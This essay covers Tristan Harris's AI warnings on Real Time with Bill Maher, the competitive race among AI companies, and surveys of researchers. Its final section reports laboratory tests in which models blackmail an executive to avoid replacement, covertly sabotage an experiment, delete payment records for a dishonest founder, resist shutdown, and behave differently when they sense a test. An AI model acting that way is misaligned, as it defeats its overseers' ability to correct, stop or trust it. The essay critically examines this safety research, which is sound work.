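# Tristan Harris's warnings about AI on Real Time with Bill Maher

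## The three interviews, 2023 to 2026

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns against the social harms of consumer technology. Bill Maher is a comedian who has hosted *Real Time*, a weekly talk show on HBO, since 2003. Maher interviewed Harris on the show on 13 October 2023, 1 August 2025 and 20 March 2026. By the last interview, Harris was warning that artificial intelligence was leading to an "anti-human future". His warnings mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by a few companies.

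Harris came to AI from product design. He studied computer science at Stanford and founded a start-up, Apture, which Google bought in 2011. At Google he became a design ethicist, studying how a product's layout and defaults steer its users. In 2018, after leaving, he set up the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. In 2020 he appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix docudrama in which former technology employees explain how social media companies profit from users' addiction. The Milken Institute, a think tank that has had him on its panels, credits him with predicting the harms of social media as early as 2013. He is known for analysing companies' incentives rather than for laboratory work, and when he told Maher how AI models behave, he was mostly relaying other people's experiments.

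*Real Time* airs on Friday nights and follows a fixed order. HBO's billing, which the website Icon Vs. Icon reprinted, lists an opening monologue, one-on-one interviews, a panel discussion and "New Rules", Maher's scripted comic editorial. Harris was a one-on-one guest each time. The panelists were politicians, political strategists and writers on public affairs, so any challenge to him on AI had to come from Maher.

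Maher had interviewed Harris on the programme before, in November 2020, two months after Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, and again in September 2021. Elon Musk had talked about AI on the show before Harris did, in an April 2023 appearance reported in the online magazine InsideHook's *Elon Musk Visited “Real Time” To Talk AI and Social Media*.

### October 2023

Little is known about the first of the three interviews. It aired in the third episode after the Hollywood writers' strike, to about 690,000 viewers. HBO billed Harris as a "tech ethicist" and podcast host. The panel was James Kirchick, a columnist for *Tablet*, and Matt Duss, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders. Hamas had attacked Israel six days earlier, and the attack dominated the news. *Bill Maher Exposes the Left's Idiocy in Supporting Hamas* (2023), on the conservative site Townhall, for example,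 covered the panel's discussion of the attack.

Nobody seems to have published a transcript or recap of what Harris said in 2023, but he very probably spoke about AI. Two months earlier, the radio host Hugh Hewitt (2023), in *Technologist Tristan Harris On "The Social Dilemma," "The A.I. Dilemma"*, had questioned him about the AI Dilemma, the presentation in which Harris and Raskin argued that competition pushes companies to release AI faster than society can make it safe. When Harris returned in 2025, Maher asked him what had changed in the industry since the last time, which strongly suggests they had discussed it before. Any predictions Harris made in the 2023 interview can't be checked from the written record, though three years would have been long enough to test them fairly.

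### August 2025

The second interview led the first episode after the show's summer break. About 0.37 million people watched, roughly half the 2023 audience and the lowest of the figures available for that season. (Such figures cover the television broadcast and leave out the clips that HBO posts on YouTube, so they understate how many people saw Harris.)

Tobias Carroll, who recaps the programme for InsideHook, gives the best account in *Bill Maher Returned From Summer Break With AI On His Mind*. When Maher asked what had changed, Harris cited "AI uncontrollability", his term for AI models trying to preserve themselves when threatened. He described it as a problem for the whole industry, saying, "It's not about one company; it's about the nature of AI itself."

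That sentence claims that models from several companies behave alike and, much more strongly, that the behaviour belongs to AI as such. Researchers can check the first claim by giving all the models the same test. But similar scores wouldn't be enough to establish the second, because they could result from training methods the companies share or from the way the researchers built the test.

*Interested in AI?* (2025), a viewer's notes posted in an online business community two days after the interview, suggests what evidence Harris offered. In the viewer's account, researchers let AI models see company letters about plans to disable them permanently, and the five leading models almost always responded by writing hidden code to prevent it. The viewer concluded that probably none of the five could now be turned off, which does not follow, because a model that resists shutdown in a staged scenario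 still runs on computers that its developer controls. The notes are second-hand and may garble what Harris said about hidden code, so they are better evidence of what one viewer took away than of his words. According to the notes, Harris also spoke about chatbots that flatter users to keep them coming back, and about cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a suicidal person.

In Carroll's account, Maher did not dispute any of it. He complained jokingly that people should have seen it coming: "This has been in every movie since I was a teenager!" Maher plainly meant that the films had foreseen the danger, but a skeptic could say that decades of films about rebellious machines have primed audiences to believe Harris's warnings.

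Harris then discussed the speed and scale at which companies are releasing the technology. Maher worried "that some people's brains will atrophy". When they turned to the contest between the United States and China, Harris argued that the key was "who's better at governing the technology", not necessarily who had the most advanced version. He was replying to the familiar objection that any American restraint hands the lead to China. If the country that governs AI best wins, regulation is a way of competing. Carroll's account does not include any explanation from Harris of what better governance would involve, or any request from Maher for one.

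### March 2026

The third interview aired on 20 March 2026, before a panel with the Democratic strategist Paul Begala and the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna. No audience figure is available. Harris appears in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that was due in American cinemas a week later. Its director, Daniel Roher, started it shortly before his first child was born because he was worried about his family's future, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). The film features AI executives, researchers and critics. Harris told Maher that optimists and pessimists needed a place to converge, which he called "a shared common moment".

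Carroll covered this episode too, in InsideHook's *Bill Maher Discussed AI and the “Anti-Human Future”*, and his report shows how far Harris's emphasis had moved since August, when the main danger was models that resist control. Much of the March conversation was about money and power. Harris described a future in which five companies hold all the wealth in the economy, and asked what happens when all of American GDP comes from AI and none from human labour. He cited the "intelligence curse", the prediction that states and companies that earn their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people. He apparently said in this part of the conversation, "This is heading towards an anti-human future." The outcome he described could come about even if AI models did exactly what their owners wanted.

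The two men also discussed a recent study which, in Carroll's summary, found AI more likely than humans to cause nuclear war. The following month, Maher made a similar but narrower claim, that AI programs choose the nuclear option in war games far more often than people do. The narrower claim is safer because war games can show how a model chooses in a simulated crisis, but the chance of a real war also depends on whether any government lets such a model influence its decisions.

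Then they asked the studio audience whether anyone was comfortable with where the technology was going, and no one was. That response doesn't reliably measure public opinion, because the audience had chosen to attend Maher's show and had just listened to Harris, and anyone who felt fine about AI would have had to admit it in front of the room.

The question does, however, illustrate the first remedy Carroll lists, which is common knowledge of the technology. Strictly, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Someone who worries about AI may assume that nobody else does and keep quiet. In a studio where no hand goes up, everyone can see that the worry is widespread. Harris seems to want *The AI Doc* to have the same effect on a larger scale. In April 2026, on the podcast of the writer Sam Harris (no relation), he compared it with *The Day After*,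 the 1983 television film about nuclear war. In the transcript from The Singju Post, he recalls that Ronald Reagan felt depressed after watching that film. People knew about nuclear war before it aired, he stresses, but the film made them face it together.

His other two remedies were international limits on certain types of AI and a lot more regulation. Carroll does not specify which types, which is the hard part of the proposal. The common-knowledge idea is meant to make such limits possible. Harris told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that the race changes once the fear of "all of us losing" is greater than each competitor's fear of losing to another. On *Real Time* these proposals sounded moderate, and Carroll thought them "pretty common-sensical". Harris was blunter in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need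 To Start Protesting!", which The Singju Post also transcribed. Carroll mentions no call for protest on Maher's show.

### What Maher pressed and what he let pass

Maher was a sympathetic host in the two documented interviews. He started by asking Harris an open question, added worries of his own, and in March joined him in putting the question to the audience. He accepted that AI models try to preserve themselves and that the nuclear finding was alarming.

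Maher can be a harder interviewer on this subject. In June 2024 his guest was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his very optimistic AI forecasts. InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Ray Kurzweil Debated AI on a New “Real Time”* describes Maher asking for predictions about future jobs, which Kurzweil did not give. When Kurzweil promised that AI would make sex better, Maher answered, "I'm not sure for everyone." Maher also worried that living mostly in virtual worlds would be bad for human bodies, and said he was not sure he wanted to live in "this brave new world". Kurzweil had to defend his forecasts, but there is no record of Harris having to defend his more pessimistic ones.

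Maher could have tested Harris without hostility by asking how the researchers set up the self-preservation tests, and whether anyone had seen the same behaviour in ordinary use. He could also have asked how one country would verify that another was keeping to a limit on AI, or what evidence would lead Harris to worry less. None of these questions appears in the recaps. Maher may have asked something that Carroll left out, since a recap of an hour-long comedy show has only a few paragraphs on each interview, and Carroll wrote both of the useful ones. Still, Carroll did note that a question went unanswered in the Kurzweil interview, and he noted nothing of the kind with Harris.

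### The monologue of 17 April 2026

Four weeks after the third interview, Maher gave his closing "New Rules" segment to AI, prompted by Claude Mythos, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic. LateNighter (2026) reports that Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company planned to give it to about 40 large firms, including Apple, Amazon and J.P. Morgan, so they could find and repair their own weak points. "You know, the good guys," Maher said. He wrote on X afterwards that he had considered doing the piece without jokes, which he had never done in 23 years, to show how different he felt this issue was.

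Maher said that when the people making AI are themselves scared of it, it is time to "shut the whole thing down" until we can work out what is going on. TV Insider's *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning* quotes the sentence in full. His evidence was largely the fears of insiders. He quoted Musk's remark that AI "scares the hell out of me", and cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models. He put the chance of extinction at 20%, about the odds, he recalled, that forecasters had given Donald Trump in 2016. The comparison fairly shows that things with a 20% chance do happen, but the number itself is less solid. 2memes-place's *P(doom)* (2026), a blog post that reads like a machine-made summary of the clip, says Maher attributed a range of 10 to 20% to Hinton. If that is right, Maher used only the top of one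 man's range.

Maher spent much of the monologue on the character of AI programs and the people in charge of them. The programs are "geniuses, but they're also psychopaths", he said in the fullest report, TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders*, and the people in charge are "like five guys" who between them could not read a social cue. He also thought the public was getting very little in return. He had expected AI to have cured cancer by now, but people had got help with their emails and obscene pictures of SpongeBob. InsideHook's *Bill Maher on AI* quotes his charge that people are "selling your humanity for bar tricks". The blog Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher’s new rule* (2026) objected that he treated the technology too dismissively and ignored the productive things it can do. A reader there pointed to AlphaFold, the protein-structure system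 whose developers won a Nobel Prize. This is a good objection to the "bar tricks" charge but not to the argument about extinction, since a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

No source reports Maher crediting Harris, though both men cited the nuclear finding and Maher's five guys resemble Harris's five companies. Maher could have made these remarks without Harris's influence. He had publicly expressed doubts about AI by 2024, the warnings he quoted had long been public, and the news about Mythos gave him reason enough to speak that week.

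Maher's demand also differs from what Harris had proposed on the same show, because Maher wanted all AI stopped and Harris wanted limits on certain types. Harris puts public understanding first because it makes the rules possible, while Maher would halt AI before the public understood it. Maher did repeat Musk's warning that regulation which merely reacts to events will come "too late", but that is an argument for early rules, which is much closer to Harris's position than to a shutdown. They differ most on other countries. Harris wanted international limits, and in August 2025 he had at least offered an answer on China. The reports of the monologue don't include anything from Maher about who would order the shutdown, or what would happen if American companies obeyed and Chinese ones carried on.

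## The race to build AI: argument, surveys and conduct

Most of what Harris told Maher rests on one argument about competition that he had worked out before the October 2023 interview. On Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense in April 2026, Tristan Harris called the arms race "the only story that matters" in AI. He attributed copyright disputes, chatbots that foster dependence in teenagers, and job losses to it. If he is right, putting more careful people in charge of one company would change little, because that company would fall behind.

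### How the AI Dilemma argues

In January 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, friends of Harris who worked at AI labs called to tell him that a big jump in capabilities was coming and that the competition between companies was out of control. They wanted him to raise the alarm. He wondered at first why they needed him, since plenty of people had worked on AI safety for a decade, but decided their policy papers weren't changing what anyone did. He and Raskin interviewed about 100 people in the field and then gave the presentation in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

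Harris's August 2023 interview with Hewitt is the nearest full statement of the argument before his *Real Time* appearance that October. Harris starts with social media, which he calls "first contact" with AI. When someone flicks to the next video, software uses the behaviour of billions of other users to predict which video will keep that person watching. The companies gave the software one narrow goal, engagement, and Harris blames the pursuit of it for addiction, loneliness and political outrage, which nobody at the companies intended.

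"Second contact" is generative AI, which produces text, images and code instead of choosing among other people's posts. Harris dates it to 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Until then he had thought of fears about AI as science fiction.

Competition forced social media companies to capture attention before their rivals did, and it now forces AI companies to release new capabilities first, whether or not they have made them safe. Harris's example was Snapchat, which pinned a chatbot to the top of its users' friend lists, first for about two million paying subscribers and then for everyone. He and Raskin had shown that the chatbot could lead a 13-year-old into a grooming situation. Snapchat said it had fixed the problem, but Harris said Raskin had reproduced it.

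The Snapchat case is good evidence of hasty release, but Harris's analogy with social media is weaker for extinction. Social media companies can profit from addiction because the harm falls on their users, but no company would profit from a catastrophe that killed its own staff and customers. Harris therefore needs another reason why anyone would risk one.

Earlier in 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Many people concluded that the signatories couldn't mean it, or they would stop building. Harris told Hewitt that each of them expects someone worse to build it if they don't, and hopes to get there first and use the lead to bring about international controls. He thought the same fear would undermine safety testing. ARC Evals, now METR, was testing whether models could deceive people or copy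 their own code to other computers. Harris said a lab might pause if the tests revealed a danger, but asked, "what would they do with the rest of the race?"

Hewitt accepted that the danger was serious but had less trust in the presentation, which included the claim that several Manhattan Project scientists killed themselves. Hewitt had looked for evidence of this and found none, and Harris retreated to a vaguer claim about people who worried about nuclear war. Hewitt asked him to publish an annotated version so that others could check it. He also complained that the presentation was vague about regulation, and Harris admitted that the first version offered no solution.

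Hewitt wanted the American government to control AI as it had controlled nuclear technology, because he thought Chinese spies would steal whatever Silicon Valley built. Harris used the same risk to argue against racing, since a faster American lab would only give China more powerful models to steal. His argument depends on poor security, because a country that guarded its models well would keep more of its lead.

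### The race as a two-company game

Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that AI is "a confrontation with game theory". A simple game with illustrative numbers makes the idea clearer. Two companies each choose whether to race or hold back, and higher payoffs are better. The second column of payoffs subtracts 3 if either company races, to represent a catastrophe that both share.

| First company / second company | Plain race | Race with a shared loss of 3 |
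|---|---|---|
| Hold back / hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Race / hold back | 4, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Hold back / race | 1, 4 | −2, 1 |
| Race / race | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

In the plain race, if a company's rival holds back, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. This happens even if neither is greedy or reckless. The same incentives explain why, in Harris's account, the companies were asking governments to "bind the race".

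With the shared loss included, a company whose rival holds back now does better by holding back too, which gets it 3 rather than the 1 it would get by racing. If the rival races, racing is still better, at −1 rather than −2. Each company does best by copying the other, so either outcome can be stable, with both holding back or both racing.

Harris made a similar point to Democracy Now! in October 2026, saying that the race changes once the fear of everyone losing exceeds the fear of losing to a rival. In the game, this happens when the shared loss is greater than 1, the amount a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. But Harris left out a condition, since even a company that greatly fears the shared loss will race if it believes its rival is racing anyway.

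If the shared loss is *c* and the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back yields 3*p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) on average, and racing yields (4 − *c*)*p* + (2 − *c*)(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/*c*. With a shared loss of 3, a company should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is more than one-third. With a loss of 1.5, that chance has to be more than two-thirds.

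Verification matters because it can raise *p*, and it matters more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a company has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could bring on the shared loss. Each must be about 76% likely to hold back for there to be a one-third chance that all four will.

In the game, two racers are assumed to be no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added more than 1 to the shared loss, each side would do best to hold back whatever its rival did, and neither would need to verify that the other was holding back.

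Harris suggested to Hewitt that inspectors might start with advanced chips, which he compared to the uranium in nuclear weapons. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of these chips, and inspectors can count them because they are physical objects. A finished model, however, is a file that a thief can copy, so counting chips would be a better check on who is training new models than on who is using stolen ones.

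### What the surveys of researchers found

The size of the shared loss depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. The AI Dilemma presentation claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI.

The claim matches one result in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. It asked some of the respondents how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more.

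Harris and Raskin therefore had a real basis for the number, but they left out disempowerment, which a respondent could think much more likely than extinction. Also, only 162 people answered that question. A different group of 149 people answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and their median answer was only 5%. A broad risk can't be less likely than one of its parts. AI Impacts suggests that the mismatch is either noise or the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

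AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. In response, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 25% gave it no chance.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the larger follow-up survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The team were collecting answers in October 2023, the month of Harris's first AI interview with Maher. Of the 661 people who answered the question about failure to control AI, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. The share was 47% and 41% on two other questions about extinction or disempowerment, and 38% on the question about long-run outcomes. "Half" is fair for the question about control, which best matches the claim,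 but "between 38% and 51%" describes the evidence better.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives two good reasons to doubt this. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. This comparison supports the 5% median but is weaker evidence for the share of respondents who gave 10% or more.

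The same researchers were also more hopeful than Harris's number implies. Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones. When asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. Being skilled at building AI doesn't make them good forecasters. In a separate 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

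These differences can change a company's best choice in the worked game. If each company would lose 30 points in the catastrophe, a 10% chance of it gives the shared loss of 3. A 5% chance gives 1.5, which doubles the trust a company needs in its rival. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected loss is about 0.1, and racing is always better again. Two companies with the same incentives could therefore choose differently just because they read the evidence differently.

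Opinion may have moved since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 were answering a different question, so the two figures don't measure a trend. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

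### Companies and governments in 2026

Harris's friends at the labs warned him privately in 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This is strong evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure Harris describes, and the signatories had something to lose by saying so.

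The race may also soon speed up. According to the signatories, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company with no rivals would also want to automate its research, so competition isn't necessarily the cause. But if AI speeds up research, a company that falls behind may find it much harder to catch up, which makes it riskier for one company to hold back alone.

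Some of Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the simple version of the race, in which a company takes every advantage it can get. In April 2026 it offered Mythos, the model that prompted Maher's monologue, to selected companies but not to the general public. Sam Harris also said on Making Sense that Anthropic had pulled back from a deal with the Pentagon because it couldn't get the agreement it wanted.

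These decisions show that a company can resist the pressure to release a model or win a contract. They are much weaker evidence about the pressure to develop models, because Anthropic had already built Mythos when it limited access. Limiting access was also a smaller sacrifice for the company than shelving the model would have been.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other industry leaders called for a more moderate pace, but President Trump refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his reason: "whoever wins AI, wins." Trump was describing an ordinary race, without the possibility that everyone loses.

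Yet Trump's government was also talking to China. That September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The talks are some evidence that the two countries can cooperate, and an incident channel could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. But neither side has announced a limit on AI development that the other could check, so the talks have probably raised the game's *p* only a little.

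A real limit would be much harder to agree on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

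Harris is more hopeful. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), he says that pressure from the public and Congress could bring together company leaders who hate losing to each other, and that other countries could force the United States and China to act. Hewitt had already objected in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party is immune to whatever Americans put on television. Public alarm may therefore change American policy but not China's.

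### Gebru, Newport and the replies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the danger lies in the companies and their power. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that their leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Two days before the interview appeared, several of those leaders joined Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. The signing fits her account because the companies got public credit for safety without taking on a legal duty.

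Her remedy could also remove the incentive to race in the worked game. If the courts made every company that raced pay damages worth more than 1 point for the harm it caused, racing would be the worse choice whatever the rival did, and no company would have to trust another. Fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't have this effect because the catastrophe would hit the careful company as well. But American courts have little power over Chinese labs, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Existing law would work best against the smaller harms that come first.

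Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he grants that there are reasons to be cynical about the company leaders, but he believes they really fear losing control. Bourgon shares that fear, so he is hardly a neutral judge. A better reply to Gebru is that the warning doesn't depend on the company leaders. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, wants governments to halt development altogether, which would ruin the companies' plans. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he says in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026).

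Harris and Gebru have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Harris told Hewitt that he feared both "cascading catastrophes", in which everyone gets dangerous AI, and "forever dystopias", in which a company or government controls it and nobody can hold the owner to account. He expected regulatory capture to be part of the second future. He and Gebru differ over whether extinction is a serious risk or a distraction that helps the companies.

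Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, accuses the companies of "doom trolling", by which he means telling customers that their own products may cause devastation. On PBS (2026), he listed several possible motives: frightening claims make a company look important to investors, attract engineers who share the fear, and may produce rules that only big companies can afford to follow. He thinks the main cause is that people in Silicon Valley have talked this way for so long that it seems normal to them.

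As examples, he said company leaders predicted the end of white-collar jobs, softened the message when they began preparing to go public, and then turned to warnings about superintelligence. He also thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. He did not consider it a revolutionary advance at finding software flaws, and Anthropic released it more widely a few weeks later with what he considered minor guardrails.

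Newport wants governments to treat AI as a normal product whose maker is responsible for its safety. He rejects the excuse that China might build something dangerous anyway, because consumer safety principles don't allow a company to sell a harmful product just because a foreign rival does. He is right about that, but Harris uses China to explain what companies do, and competition with China can motivate them even if it doesn't justify their conduct. Product rules would also apply mainly to models that companies sell, but some of the risk comes from models they use only internally.

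The charge of trolling is harder to sustain against people who gain little from the hype. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) adds that a colleague of the researcher who gave the warning had resigned over similar concerns, which is hard to explain as an attempt to promote a former employer's product.

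Newport said an Anthropic report finally made him "snap" by warning that the company's coding tool was on a path to improving itself until people lost control of AI. The fear is not limited to Anthropic, since *Pacing the Frontier*, with signatories from several companies, had described a similar danger the month before. It presented loss of control as a real risk if automated research speeds up progress too much, not as the path AI is already on.

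## Tests of blackmail, shutdown resistance and nuclear escalation

When Harris warned Maher about "AI uncontrollability" in August 2025, he was summarising laboratory tests that he has described more fully elsewhere. He explained the best known test to Bartlett that November, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed. An AI model reads a fictional company's email and learns that the company plans to replace it and that an executive is having an affair with an employee. Harris said the model "independently" comes up with the idea of blackmailing the executive to keep itself alive. He said that Anthropic had run the test on all the leading models, and that they chose blackmail between 79% and 96% of the time.

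### The blackmail test

Harris describes the scenario accurately, but his range of blackmail rates covers only five of the models tested. Anthropic published the experiment in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, its term for when an AI model acting on its own in a task chooses to harm the organisation it works for. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic tested 16 models, and he reproduces a chart of five. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic made a weaker claim about the whole group, that models from every developer did something harmful of this kind "in at least some cases".

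He also leaves out that the models had few choices. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers built the test so that Claude had only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. The 96% is therefore how often Claude chose blackmail when nearly every other option was closed off, not the chance that a model in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. The design is reasonable, because researchers who want to know whether a model will ever do something have to create conditions in which it might.

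A sharper objection is that the researchers more or less suggested the motive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Wyatt Walls, who found evidence that the model's self-preservation depended on one line in its instructions about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. If so, "independently" is too strong. Walls still found this worrying because many real instructions will also be badly written, and Mowshowitz expects people to routinely give models this sort of instruction.

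Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had made the general form of this criticism a few weeks before Harris's August interview. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts produced wonderful anecdotes, but when the psychologist Herb Terrace went through hours of video of his chimpanzee, Nim, he realised that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to rely less on striking transcripts, run proper control conditions, and stop describing models in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. They also distinguish a model's propensity to do something from its capability to do it. A model may try to prevent a shutdown without being able to, and accounts of these tests often omit this distinction.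 They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

Anthropic's study partly meets the demand for controls. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers removed the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, leaving only the threat of replacement. In a companion scenario, some models leaked company secrets when there was a conflict of goals but no threat.

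The researchers also studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can change how it behaves. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This is some evidence against the view that the model blackmailed because it was playing a role for a test. It isn't decisive, since a model's written conclusion may not reflect what drove its choice.

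### Newer models, and models that notice the test

On Making Sense in April 2026, Harris said that officials tend to dismiss the blackmail result as "coaxing". He added that Anthropic had trained a later model to blackmail far less, but that models had become better at recognising tests and were changing their behaviour more as a result.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also tested for other failures and found some. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI lab objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took one covert action in 20 runs, and ten other models took none in 200 runs. All ten sometimes interfered without permission, but they told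 the team.

Self-preservation plays no part in that scenario. In another, the problem was that the model was too obedient to a dishonest user, which "uncontrollability" describes poorly. GPT-5.5, working for the fictional founder of a failing start-up, sent investors a misleading figure and then deleted the record of a suspicious payment because the founder asked it to. In a different run, it disobeyed the founder and warned the investors.

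Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately searched for failures, adjusted the sabotage scenario while testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran it too few times to rank the models. A low score for another model may only mean that the researchers didn't find a version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

Their results also complicate what Harris said about awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment at a similar rate whether it mentioned this (7 of 12 runs) or not (4 of 8), whereas Claude Opus 4 had behaved far better in runs it identified as tests. The comparison is weak because there were so few runs, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Still, awareness makes test scores harder to interpret, because it can make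 a model look either safer or less safe than it is. The improvement on blackmail is hard to interpret for this reason, since the test is now famous and a model could have learned to behave well in that scenario without becoming more trustworthy in others.

### Shutdown resistance

On *Real Time*, Harris spoke of models trying to preserve themselves. The blackmail test can't really establish that, because being replaced also stops a model from finishing its work, and it could be resisting for either reason. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test of shutdown resistance, which is when a model prevents or delays being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls Palisade's test the most comprehensive assessment so far.

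Palisade's researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Telling them to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

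Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to treat the shutdown as more than an interruption. Later work at Google DeepMind supports him. When researchers there added exact directions for complying to the strengthened instruction, three leading models stopped resisting. The models also did not resist when told that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system, although a model trying to survive should have resisted more. For those three models, at least, confusion about which instruction took priority explains the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation.

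Thorstad adds that nothing in the maths task could have caused serious harm, that it was only one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He is right that the results don't come close to showing that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But I find the Grok 4 results less reassuring than he does.

The reason a system keeps running matters little to an operator who needs to shut it down. It took several attempts to find wording that worked.

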